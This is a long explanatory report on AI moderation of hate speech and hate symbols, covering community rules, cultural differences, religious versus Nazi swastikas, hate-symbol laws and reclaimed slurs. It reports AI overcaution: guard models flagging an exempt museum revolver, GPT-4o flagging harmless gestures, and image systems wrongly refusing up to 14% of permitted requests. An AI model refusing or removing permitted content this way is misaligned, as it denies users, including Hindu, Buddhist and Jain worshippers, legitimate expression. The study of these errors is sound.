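A community's own rules are also part of the context. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, explains that some norms apply across the whole site, some to groups of similar communities and some to one community only. Crude software can misapply all of them. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that removed a comment as racist because the writer had greeted a "fellow europoor". Another filter, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics,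 matched the letters "tren" inside "entrenched".

The same study covers 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, many of them political. Moderators, including bots, disagreed in about one in seven cases. In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, and the human usually restored what the bot had removed.

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models a community's name, description and rules, together with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and coin-flipping gets about 0.5, the best model, a Llama, scored 0.61 on decisions that human moderators hadn't disputed and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash did no better overall. The prompts left out the thread, which the moderators could read, so this isn't a fair test of what a model could do with the same information. But *Decoding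 the Rule Book* (2025) also found that models struggle with community-specific rules that go beyond incivility and hate speech. A short written rule may leave out too much of what moderators have learned by applying it.

### Should a model guess who is speaking?

The speaker's identity can matter a great deal, especially with slurs. Yet *ModelCitizens* (2025), which introduces a dataset labelled by the communities concerned, reports that popular datasets for training toxicity detectors often omit it. A developer might be tempted to have the model infer the speaker's ethnicity, religion or sexuality from names, photographs and dialect instead.

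Guessing whether a user is gay would work badly even if privacy didn't matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are gay, and a model guesses correctly for 80% of the gay users and 80% of the others. It labels 80 gay users as gay, but also 180 who aren't, so about seven in ten of the people it labels gay are not. It misses 20 gay users, probably those who least fit the stereotype, and they would lose an exemption written for them. Even a correct guess doesn't show whether a slur is harmful, since people can use one cruelly within their own group and outsiders can quote one in solidarity. In the Argentine case, the Oversight Board relied on the poem and its political setting, not on the poet's sexuality.

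The guess also leaves a record, and a log entry that marks someone as gay, or as having left their religion, could endanger them in a country that punishes either. The person never agreed to the guess. For an automated judge that handles millions of posts, the gain in accuracy looks too small to justify guessing.

What speakers choose to say about themselves is a better source. The Board has recommended that Meta let users indicate in an appeal that their post falls under an exception. A user could then explain, without revealing anything about their identity, that they were condemning a word. But anyone can type such a claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing in the conversation authenticates it, so whoever writes the text can gain extra weight by claiming the right source.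 A judge should treat a stated identity as weak evidence that the rest of the post can outweigh.

The community setting is harder to fake. If a post appears in a forum that gay users run, and other members respond warmly, a model has good reason to read a slur as friendly without labelling anyone. Hostile outsiders sometimes flood such forums, so the replies matter as well as the location. This cue doesn't help with posts to the general public, such as the Argentine poet's.

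### Country, audience and date

In *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judged the same 300 memes, each translated into their own language. At least five people in each country judged each meme, and the majority decided that country's label. On average, the labels from any two countries matched for 74% of the memes, ranging from 67% for the United States and India to 78% for the United States and Germany.

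Culture explains only part of this disagreement. Two randomly formed groups of annotators from all five countries agreed 79% of the time. The gap due to country is therefore about five percentage points on average, and about twelve between the United States and India. Seven people with ties to both the United States and India reviewed the memes on which the two countries differed. They attributed the differences mostly to social norms and sensitivity about minorities, and only about 5% to language errors.

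Local history can also matter. One meme carried the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators labelled it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, mass assaults by crowds in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and set off a dispute over refugees.

Bui and colleagues also tested five large models from 2024. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the model agreed most with the American labels. With English memes, GPT-4o matched the American label 76% of the time and the Indian label 63%. Prompting in the local language made no meaningful difference, and naming the country generally made the match slightly worse. American annotators labelled 51% of the memes as hateful and Chinese annotators 63%, so a model that follows American judgments could leave up memes that most Chinese viewers would find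 hateful.

The same gesture can also mean different things in different countries. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) asked people from the relevant regions about 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can offend women in Vietnam. The "OK" sign has a homophobic meaning in Turkey that is unrelated to its use by white supremacists.

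When shown pictures of the gestures, GPT-4o correctly classified 87% of the offensive gesture-country pairs but only 42% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted a pair as offensive if even one annotator, usually out of five, called it hateful, so GPT-4o was flagging gestures that no annotator had called hateful. But when asked whether people could use a gesture for its friendly American meaning in a country where it is offensive, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 83% of the time.

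Describing a scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's gathering in Vietnam, made little difference to language models' judgments, but it led models given pictures to flag even more harmless gestures. The image generator DALL-E 3 refused 10.7% of requests for offensive gestures when the prompt named only the country, and 4.5% when it also described a scene.

These models were all from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones still perform unevenly across cultures, but they don't always err by flagging too much. When Xing and colleagues gave Gemini 3 memes from Weibo, it flagged none of the harmless ones but caught only 17% of the hateful ones.

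Wang, Ren and colleagues tested several models on memes from six language communities in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026). On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.66 with English instructions and 0.67 with instructions in the memes' own language, while GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 0.62 to 0.55. With English instructions, adding one example of each label, picked by native speakers, raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 0.57 to 0.65. Examples chosen by local people may therefore help a model more than naming the country.

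Translating captions into English lowered scores for every model. One Arabic meme showed an exaggerated complaint from a lovers' quarrel, roughly "you've put me off girls". Google Translate turned it into "You made me hate girls", and the translated version was wrongly classified as hate speech. A judge should read the original wording whenever it can, even if it also sees a translation.

Country is often only a proxy for audience. A model should judge crossed fingers differently in a photo for an American friend than in an advertisement for Vietnamese women, even if the same person posts both. The date can matter just as much, since the Cologne caption would have been an ordinary holiday joke in 2014. Platforms already record dates and can easily give them to a model, but the caption's date helps only if the model also has information about what happened in Cologne.

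### Combining cues with odds

Odds give a judge a simple way to combine several cues. In an invented example, the base rate for a rune is one hateful post in every 20 that show it, so the starting odds of a hateful meaning are 1 to 19. Each cue then multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times more common the cue is in hateful posts than in harmless ones. If a known extremist slogan appears in 20% of the hateful posts and 1% of the harmless ones, its factor is 20. If a weapon appears in 30% of the hateful posts and 10% of the harmless ones, its factor is 3.

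The odds that a post with the rune, the slogan and the weapon is hateful are 1/19 × 20 × 3, or 60 to 19, which is a probability of 60/79, about 76%. Cues that suggest a harmless use have factors below 1. A museum label, for example, might divide the odds by ten.

Multiplying like this is correct only if the cues are independent within each kind of post. The slogan must not change the likelihood of a weapon among hateful posts or among harmless ones. Real posts often break this condition. Extremists may put slogans and guns together, as in the "Defend Europe" post, and the harmless posts that contain the slogan may mostly be news reports that reproduce the extremists' pictures. If weapons are as common in those reports as in the extremists' posts, the weapon adds no evidence once the judge has seen the slogan. Its factor is 1, so the odds stay at 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%.

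The mistake of multiplying anyway is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as treating related signals as independent, so that agreement between them looks like corroboration.

Whether 25 percentage points matter depends on how sure the judge has to be before removing a post. Let *p* be the probability that the post is hateful, *R* the cost of a wrongful removal and *L* the cost of wrongly leaving a hateful post up. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, because it does harm only if the post was harmless. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *pL*. Removal is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to:

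*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

If wrongly removing a post is three times as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the threshold for removal is 75%. A judge that counts the weapon in full gets 76% and removes the post, while one that accounts for the overlap gets 51% and leaves it up. To justify removal, the weapon would need a factor of at least 2.85 after the slogan is counted, which is nearly all of its original weight. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50% and both judges remove the post. The platform has to decide how bad each mistake is, and the answer should vary with the case. A wrongful removal is worse if it brings an account ban, and wrongly leaving a post up is worse if the post calls for an attack.

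Recent models can do this kind of arithmetic well when given the numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models artificial puzzles with six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompts stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from a source counted as three independent reports when their errors were independent, about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and one when they were exact copies. Cues on a post can also partly overlap, so the weapon's true factor may well lie between 1 and 3.

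A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 puzzles and did worse, because it made them discard useful evidence. They had been almost exactly right without it. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 do worse with independent reports, but helped it when the reports were copies. A blanket warning against double counting in a moderation prompt could therefore cause new mistakes.

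Nobody tells a moderation model how strongly slogans and weapons are related, but a platform could estimate this from past decisions that people have checked. Among posts with the slogan, it would count how many hateful posts and how many harmless posts also show a weapon. If the platform has too few cases, the judge can run the calculation twice, once with the second cue at full weight and once without it. If the verdict changes, as it does for this rune, the judge should treat the post as unclear.

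## How can a model tell a religious swastika from a Nazi one?

Some Hindu, Buddhist and Jain swastikas have the same outline as the Nazi emblem, so a model usually has to rely on the surroundings to tell them apart.

### What the symbol means in three religions

The word "swastika" comes from the Sanskrit *svastika*, which means roughly "bringer of well-being". Hindus associate the symbol with good fortune and with Ganesha, the elephant-headed god they invoke before starting anything new. They draw it on thresholds, wedding cards, new cars and the first page of a new account book, often in red powder or paste and sometimes with a dot in each of its four quarters.

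Buddhists place the swastika on the chest or footprints of Buddha images. In East Asia it is also a written character, 卍, and Japanese maps use it to mark Buddhist temples.

For Jains, the four arms stand for the four states into which a soul can be reborn: heavenly being, human, animal or plant, and inhabitant of hell. Three dots above the arms represent right faith, right knowledge and right conduct, and a crescent with a dot above those represents the liberated soul. Jain worshippers often lay out the whole figure in grains of rice. When the dots and crescent are present, the Jain swastika is the easiest religious version to recognise.

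The Nazi party adopted its version of the swastika in 1920. It is usually black, with arms pointing clockwise, and tilted at 45 degrees in a white disc on a red background. Germans called it the Hakenkreuz, or "hooked cross".

### Why shape, tilt and colour mislead

A swastika looks the same after a quarter turn, so its basic shape can vary only in the direction of its arms and its tilt. Arm direction is an unreliable guide, despite the popular rule that the religious version turns left and the Nazi one turns right. Most Hindu swastikas turn clockwise, as the Nazi emblem does. The East Asian temple sign usually turns counterclockwise, but a mirrored selfie or a flag photographed from behind reverses either symbol, and vandals sometimes draw the Nazi version backwards.

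Tilt is better evidence, since most religious swastikas stand upright. But Nazi organisations sometimes used upright ones too, and a swastika on a round plate or a temple floor can appear at any angle in a photograph. Colour is less reliable than tilt. Red is auspicious for Hindus, so a red and white swastika may well come from a wedding, and the temple sign on a printed map is often black.

Even a fairly good shape cue can mislead if a model ignores how common Nazi swastikas are in a community. Suppose that 90% of Nazi swastikas are tilted and only 10% of religious ones are. In a community where 1% of swastikas are Nazi, a tilted one has only a one in 12 chance of being Nazi. Where 60% are Nazi, an upright one still has a one in seven chance of being Nazi. If a model relied on tilt alone, most of the people it accused in the first community would be innocent, and it would miss a tenth of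 the Nazi swastikas in both.

### What the surroundings can show

Ritual objects help much more. A neo-Nazi's picture is unlikely to contain oil lamps, marigolds, a brass pot topped with a coconut or a statue of Ganesha. But lamps, marigolds and Ganesha tend to appear together at Diwali, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cues would be. Text such as a Diwali greeting, the name of a temple or a map legend can also help. The SS bolts, the Nazi eagle, the death's head, the number 88 and white supremacist slogans suggest that the swastika is a Nazi one.

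A model should be more careful in using location. In its submission to the Oversight Board on Meta's symbols case, the ADL wrote that the swastika's hateful meaning is dominant "only in western culture". The ADL considers it an innocuous symbol of good fortune in Asia, and in religions that began there but have spread elsewhere. A model could wrongly treat this as a rule about countries, but Priyanka Sharma and Sheetal Deo, whose Diwali decorations drew complaints, lived in Australia and the United States. The country can inform the model's first estimate, but context such as a doorstep full of lamps should be able to override it.

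A model can identify the symbol correctly and still misjudge the post. Someone might repost a photograph of a swastika on a Hindu family's doorstep and add that people like this should go back where they came from. A judge that checks only whether the swastika is Nazi will correctly find that it isn't, and will miss the caption's abuse of the family.

A museum photograph has the opposite problem, because the emblem is Nazi but the post is harmless. Guard models can misjudge museum displays even when a written policy exempts them. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave QwenGuard a policy that allowed weapons in historical and educational displays, along with a picture of an old revolver in a museum-like setting. QwenGuard marked the picture unsafe on the grounds that firearms broke the rules. Their own model treated the revolver as a historical curiosity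 and allowed the picture. One example is little evidence of how often guard models make this mistake, but judging a Nazi flag in a display case requires the same reasoning.

A neo-Nazi may write "ancient symbol of peace" under a swastika. If the picture shows a tilted black swastika in a white disc next to SS bolts, the model should treat it as a Nazi symbol despite the caption, since no Hindu, Buddhist or Jain tradition uses SS bolts. If the picture shows only a plain upright swastika, the caption may be true, and the account's other public posts are probably the best remaining evidence. Sincere spiritual language can also accompany an extremist message, which is roughly how most of the Oversight Board read the Kolovrat post.

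### How laws write the exception

Legislators have worded this distinction in different ways. The newest version is Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026), the Combatting Hate Act, which received royal assent on 18 June 2026. Its provisions came into force on 18 July, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026).

| Law | Symbols it covers | What else the offence requires | What it exempts |
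|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 86a of the criminal code | Symbols of outlawed organisations, and close lookalikes | Public use or distribution | Civic education, opposing unconstitutional movements, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, and similar purposes |
| Australia, federal ban passed in 2023 and in force from January 2024 | The Nazi Hakenkreuz, the SS bolts and terrorist groups' symbols | A public display that spreads or could incite hatred, or that would probably offend or intimidate a targeted group | Religious, academic, educational, artistic, literary or scientific purposes not contrary to the public interest, and news reporting |
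| California, AB 2282, signed in 2022 and in force from January 2023 | The Nazi Hakenkreuz, nooses and similar marks | An intention to terrorise people at places such as homes, schools and houses of worship, or reckless disregard of that risk | The ancient swastikas of Hinduism, Buddhism and Jainism, which the law expressly does not target |
| Canada, Bill C-9 | The "Nazi Hakenkreuz", the SS bolts, nooses, listed terrorist entities' symbols, and close lookalikes | Wilfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group by displaying the symbol in public | Legitimate purposes, including "journalism, education or art", not contrary to the public interest |

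Australia's list of exempt purposes includes religion, but Germany's doesn't. A Hindu who displays a swastika on a door in Germany would have to argue either that it isn't an outlawed organisation's symbol or that worship is similar to the listed purposes. German courts have considered more than a symbol's shape. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice held that the ban doesn't cover displays that plainly oppose Nazism, such as a crossed-out swastika.

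Canada's list doesn't name religion either, although the word "including" leaves room for it. A separate clause covers any symbol that "so nearly resembles" a banned one that it is likely to be mistaken for it, and many Hindu swastikas closely resemble the Hakenkreuz. So the use of the name "Hakenkreuz" in the list protects a Diwali decoration less than it first appears to.

The stronger protection is the requirement that a person wilfully promote hatred. The Act defines hatred as an "intense and extreme" emotion associated with vilification and detestation, and adds that a statement doesn't promote hatred merely because it offends or hurts someone. A family that draws a swastika to welcome guests isn't promoting hatred, even if the symbol offends the neighbours, so it doesn't need a defence. The Attorney General must also consent to any prosecution.

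The Act has a further defence for someone who displays a symbol in good faith to point out hateful material so that it can be removed. An example is a user who posts a photograph of a swastika on a synagogue wall and asks the city to clean it off. An AI judge could easily mistake that post for the vandalism itself.

For an AI judge, these laws suggest three questions:

1. **Meaning:** do the objects, text and setting suggest a religious swastika or the Nazi emblem?
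2. **Message:** whichever it is, does the post attack a group, praise Nazism or threaten someone?
3. **Purpose:** if the emblem is Nazi, which words or details in the post support a purpose such as teaching, reporting or art?

In the insult about the Hindu family, the swastika has a religious meaning, but the message is hateful. The museum flag has a Nazi meaning, but its message isn't hateful, and the display case suggests an educational purpose. In the picture of the neo-Nazi with SS bolts, the caption claims a religious meaning, but the rest of the picture contradicts it.

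A judge also needs a rule for images that come without context, and the German and Canadian approaches differ here. Under the German approach, anyone who shows a Nazi emblem in public needs an exempt purpose, so an unexplained Nazi flag is a problem. Under the Canadian approach, the prosecution has to prove wilful hatred, so the same flag may not be an offence without further evidence. A platform could reasonably ask for less proof than a court, because deleting a post is much milder than Canada's maximum sentence of two years in prison. But a model prompted only with "swastikas are banned, with exceptions" will probably follow the German approach, and it may require an explanation from Hindus too.

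### The argument over the word

During consultations on the Canadian bill, the Hindu group CoHNA asked legislators to write "Nazi Hakenkreuz" instead of "swastika". According to New India Abroad, a news site for the Indian diaspora, CoHNA argued that the swastika is sacred to Hindus, Jains and Buddhists and that the law shouldn't equate it with Nazi Germany's emblem. CoHNA welcomed the final text. South Asian Herald's *C-9 Takes Effect Across Canada* credited Canadian Hindus with helping to shape the law, but warned that its effect would depend on how the authorities interpret and enforce it.

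A coalition of Jewish groups also welcomed the Act, calling it "an important step forward" that gives police and prosecutors more tools to protect targeted communities (JNS, *Canada passes Combating Hate Act*). Hindu and Jewish groups had already appeared together in California. Pine (2022) reported in *ADL event about California hate bill affirms Hindu-Jewish solidarity on swastikas* that the ADL "strongly supports" the right to display the ancient Hindu symbol, as distinct from the Nazi one.

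These Hindu and Jewish organisations agree that the law should act against Nazi displays and should not punish worship. There is still disagreement over how far the public can be expected to tell the religious symbol from the Nazi one, since some Jewish leaders think the swastika can't be redeemed. A Holocaust survivor who sees one on a neighbour's door may be frightened before anyone can explain it, whatever word the statute uses for the Nazi symbol.

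The choice of word may matter more for software. Read literally, a policy that forbids "swastikas" covers the one on Sharma's doorstep, while a policy that forbids "the Nazi Hakenkreuz" doesn't. Changing the wording is easy, so it seems worth doing. But a model taught that "swastika" always means the religious symbol would misread many ordinary sentences about the Second World War, because most English speakers, historians included, use the word for the Nazi emblem.

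### What tests of models can and can't show

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev et al., 2023), a paper from Google, gave detecting hateful symbols in images as an example of an analysis that was "not yet technically feasible". Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have improved a great deal since then, but there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that reports how often they confuse matched images of religious and Nazi swastikas.

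The closest test of this is probably the benchmark by Piao and colleagues. They did not specify swastikas for the pictures, but one of their five policies treats a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain swastika as safe "where the intent is clearly religious and not hateful". It also exempts a Nazi flag in a museum exhibit. Google's Gemini generated all five policies. The researchers ran 11 models on 62 pairs of pictures, each with an unsafe image and an edited, harmless version. Under the policy that exempts religious swastikas, two models had an F1 of zero and the best had 23 out of 100. That best model reached 73 under a stricter policy closer to ordinary social norms.

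These scores suggest that writing an exemption into the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it, which the QwenGuard example shows more directly. They don't show that models fail on religious swastikas, because the policy covers many other subjects and Piao and colleagues give no separate result for symbols. F1 also falls quickly when a lenient policy forbids very little. If only five of the 124 pictures broke the rules, a model that caught all five but wrongly flagged 35 others would score 22. The models were also small by current standards.

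Other studies mostly measure whether models notice harm. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) examines hateful messages hidden inside generated pictures and, for comparison, shows them openly. Moderation classifiers detected only about 30% of the openly displayed hate symbols on average. For models that describe what they see, the grading instructions accept an answer that either identifies the swastika or only calls the image offensive or hateful. A model that labelled every swastika hateful, including those on temples in Japan, could do very well on a test like that.

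*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son et al., 2026) had language models rate the harm in descriptions of 10,709 scenes that seem ordinary to most people but are harmful in one culture. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 7.74 from a judge given a persona and background knowledge from the relevant region, and 6.92 from the same model without them. The two judges gave almost identical scores to scenes whose harm can be recognized without local knowledge.

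On the East Asian scenes, the judge averaged 7.67 with East Asian background, 7.45 with no background and 7.16 with European background, so the wrong region's history was worse than none. By analogy, a model that knows the swastika only from twentieth-century Europe may be poorly prepared to judge one in a Buddhist temple. But the analogy is loose, because Jang and colleagues tested whether local knowledge exposes hidden harm, while a model looking at a temple needs that knowledge to recognise that there is no harm. They also removed symbols with disputed or strongly context-dependent meanings before releasing the benchmark, and the swastika's meaning depends strongly on context.

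A simple test could show the model the same upright clockwise swastika on a Diwali doorstep, a Jain rice offering, a neo-Nazi's jacket and a museum label, then repeat each scene with a tilted one. If the model's verdict changed with the tilt but not with the scene, it would be relying on shape.

### What image generators allow

An image generator has to make this distinction before any picture exists. OpenAI relaxed its rules on hateful symbols in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allows these symbols in a "critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", as long as users don't clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained why in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She acknowledged the swastika's painful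 history but wrote that it also appears in "genuinely educational or cultural contexts", and that a complete ban could erase meaningful conversations. Instead, she wrote, OpenAI would work on better ways to identify and refuse harmful misuse.

Jang's word "cultural" fits a Diwali card better than the formal rule's wording does. Someone who wants a swastika for a prayer room isn't criticising the symbol or teaching about it, and "neutral" is an odd description of worship. The sensible reading is that a religious swastika isn't a hateful symbol, so the rule doesn't restrict it. A model that starts by classifying every swastika as hateful can't read the rule this way.

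In OpenAI's system, the chat model could refuse a harmless request, a classifier could block the prompt, or a separate check could block the finished picture. On prompts derived from outside testers' attempts to break the safeguards, the blocking filters alone wrongly refused about 6% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that to about 14% but cut the share of cases with a forbidden output from 4.5% to 2.9%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the full system wrongly refused fewer than 1%.

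OpenAI didn't break these figures down by symbol. A request for a wedding invitation with a swastika is innocent, but it contains a word that often appears in hateful prompts, so its chance of refusal may be closer to 14% than to 1%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, has even less information about this kind of mistake. It gives no rate of wrongful refusals and sets out no rule for religious or educational symbols. It reports that the main model showed users a forbidden image in 0.36% of tests designed to produce hateful pictures, the same rate as its predecessor. For extremism the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but those percentages are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts, in which case the improvement was one picture. Both rates count only forbidden images that reached users, so a model that refused to make any Diwali card would score no worse.

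There is little public evidence of AI judges wrongly removing or refusing religious swastikas. The objections to Sharma's and Deo's decorations came from people, not AI judges, and Meta's enforcement data can't show how often the company wrongly removes a particular symbol. It is therefore unclear whether Hindu, Buddhist and Jain users are losing very few posts or many.

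## When is a slur reclaimed, and can models tell?

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride, solidarity or familiarity. Meta's rules allow such uses when the speaker's intention is clear, so an AI judge that applies those rules has to recognise reclaimed uses. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes a reclaimed use from an insult, and a judge would look for different evidence depending on which theory it followed.

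### Two theories of reclamation

In *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), the philosopher Robin Jeshion argues that slurs are reclaimed in two main ways. In pride reclamation, people use a slur openly to express pride in their group and offer it to everyone else as a suitable name for them. "Queer" is the usual example. In insular reclamation, people use the slur with one another to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and outsiders may not join in. The n-word is the usual example. The distinction explains why a straight reporter can write about "queer cinema" but a white reporter can't greet a Black colleague with the n-word, even though the targeted group began the reclamation in both cases.

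*Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) describes the four stages in Jeshion's account of how a slur is reclaimed. At first, the word is conventionally an insult. A few speakers then break that convention, for instance by calling themselves queer with obvious pride. Others copy them, not always for political reasons. Eventually a new convention either replaces the old one or exists alongside it, in which case the word has two meanings.

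The history of "queer" was messier than four stages suggest. At New York's Pride parade in 1990, activists handed out a flyer called "Queers Read This", urging readers to reclaim the word and unite under it against homophobic institutions. Television programmes later used it as a fashionable synonym for "gay", which the activists had not intended, and other people went on using it as an insult. An AI judge reading posts from the early 2000s would have found radical, fashionable and hostile uses of the word, and could not have sorted them just by knowing whether the speaker was gay.

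Claudia Bianchi's rival theory, from 2014, explains friendly uses of a slur without giving the word a new meaning. The speaker echoes the bigot's word while making it clear that they reject the bigot's attitude, much as a sarcastic person repeats a foolish remark to mock it. In Bianchi's example, which Jusińska recounts, two gay friends are talking about a new colleague, and one says he is sure the man is an f-word (here and below, the anti-gay slur). He is asserting that the colleague is gay while mocking the idea that gay people deserve contempt, and his friend understands this.

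Bianchi therefore treats group membership as evidence that a speaker doesn't share the contempt a slur expresses. Listeners can usually assume this of a gay man who uses a homophobic slur. A straight man may reject the contempt just as firmly, and his friends may know that, but anyone who overhears him could think he means the insult. Bianchi accepts that selected outsiders can use a slur in tightly controlled settings where their rejection of the contempt is equally clear.

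Under Jeshion's theory, a judge needs to know whether the community has opened each slur to outsiders, while under Bianchi's it should look for signs that the speaker rejects the insult. Jusińska argues that the theories are compatible, because enough ironic echoes can eventually create a new convention, and a judge can reasonably use both. But neither helps much with a short post from a stranger. The friend's remark about his colleague would look like plain abuse if someone posted it without the surrounding conversation. The Argentine poem was easier to judge because the other seven images showed what the poet was doing with the slurs.

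### How far insiders agree

Developers often try to fill this gap by asking members of the targeted group to label posts. In the IYKYK study, published in April 2026, Chance and colleagues examined whether those members agree on the labels. They collected about 12,000 posts from X and added examples from existing hate-speech datasets. For each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word), they chose 100 posts that an automated classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic.

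The 21 annotators were recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for AI researchers. Each chose a slur that their own community had reclaimed and labelled all 100 posts containing it. They received no training and were asked not to look anything up and to answer from their own experience rather than as representatives of a group.

The table shows how much they agreed on each question, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative number is worse than chance. Researchers usually want about 0.80.

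| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is in-group, is this pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context (quotation, sarcasm, sexualization and so on)? | 0.13 | 0.22 | -0.03 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | -0.07 |
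| If the author is in-group, should a moderation model report the post as hate speech? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| If the author is out-group, should it report the post? | 0.24 | 0.25 | -0.06 |

No figure is above 0.33. The annotators had particular trouble with Jeshion's distinction. Depending on the slur, they were unanimous on only 3% to 7% of posts, and in nearly all of those, everyone had answered "neither". They never unanimously chose "pride" or "insular". Even with those two answers merged into a single "reclaimed" label, agreement was only 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and -0.03 for the n-word, which means the Black annotators agreed slightly less on the n-word than chance would predict.

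This suggests that people can't reliably apply the distinction to single posts, and a moderation policy that required an AI judge to do so would be risky. It doesn't refute Jeshion, who was describing how communities change a word's conventions over decades.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post joked that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator thought it was about Beyoncé's album *Lemonade* and another thought it was nonsense, so they labelled its context differently. Other posts hardly fitted the questions. In some, the f-word was British or Australian slang for a cigarette, and in at least one the b-word meant a female dog.

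Personal history mattered too. In interviews with seven of the annotators, one trans person said they didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed by cisgender gay men, so to them even a gay man's friendly use was an outsider's. Another interviewee heard more malice in the n-word's "-er" ending and more reclamation in "-a". A third wondered how far to trust any one person's report of harm, when removing the post might harm the people who were using the word for their own reasons, and concluded, "I don't know what a better world would be like."

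These annotators were also an estimated 56 percentage points more likely to change their reporting decision based on who the author was when a post quoted the n-word than when it used the word to discuss identity. Chance and colleagues warn that they have too little data to establish such effects. If the difference holds up, an AI judge that correctly recognises a quotation may still need to consider who is quoting.

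The samples are small. Six people labelled the n-word posts, and the paper gives conflicting counts for the other two slurs. One passage lists nine annotators for the f-word and six for the b-word, but elsewhere the numbers are reversed. The first passage is probably a slip, because the totals in the results, 600 labels for the f-word and 900 for the b-word, fit six and nine annotators. With six annotators, one person with unusual readings can lower the agreement a good deal. Chance and colleagues don't claim that their annotators represent anyone else, and their main argument doesn't depend on it. A handful of AI researchers is enough to show that insiders can differ, but not how much Black, gay or women users differ in general.

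Of the 300 posts, 146 came from Twitter and 141 from Dynahate, a dataset whose contributors wrote examples to fool a hate-speech detector, according to a later audit by Chance and Chang. Asking annotators to suppose that an in-group member wrote such a text is rather artificial. Dynahate also supplied 65 of the b-word posts but only 32 of the f-word posts, so some apparent differences between slurs could be differences between datasets.

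### The gap with Perspective API

For the last two questions in the table, annotators judged every post twice, once supposing the author belonged to their group and once supposing the author didn't. This changed their answers a great deal. For the n-word, 24% of answers favoured reporting the post if the author was in-group, and 54% if the author was out-group.

Perspective API received only the text of each post, so it gave each one a single "identity attack" score. Chance and colleagues compared that score with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. If one annotator in six would report a post and Perspective scored it 0.70, the gap would be about 0.53. They then averaged the gaps over the 100 posts for each slur.

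| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in favour of reporting, in-group author | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Answers in favour of reporting, out-group author | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Average gap with Perspective, in-group author | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Average gap with Perspective, out-group author | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The difference is largest for the n-word, with a gap of 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group authors. Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective in effect treats people who write the n-word as outsiders. The 0.42 gap is persuasive evidence because Perspective scored every n-word post at 0.40 or higher, while most annotators would have left most of these posts alone if a Black person had written them. One of the posts with the largest gaps said only that someone had "DOUBLED DOWN" and used the n-word as a casual term for him.

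Perspective's average gap of 0.14 is poor evidence that it could tell outsiders' hostile uses of the n-word from their other uses. Annotators agreed no better than chance about which n-word posts to report if an outsider had written them. If six people each say yes 54% of the time regardless of the post, the share of yes answers for a post will typically differ from 54% by about 17 percentage points. A tool that ignored the text and gave every post a score of 0.54 would therefore have an average gap of about 0.17, only slightly worse than Perspective's.

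The comparison also assumes that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance that a person would want the post reported. Platforms don't have to read the scores that way and can set a higher cut-off, but this wouldn't help Perspective distinguish the posts it scored wrongly. Its largest errors included high scores for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname, and a post that repeated several slurs to ridicule people who talk that way. It also gave a low score to a post that used the b-word in telling someone they had never played sports in their life, though most annotators wanted that post reported if the author was out-group.

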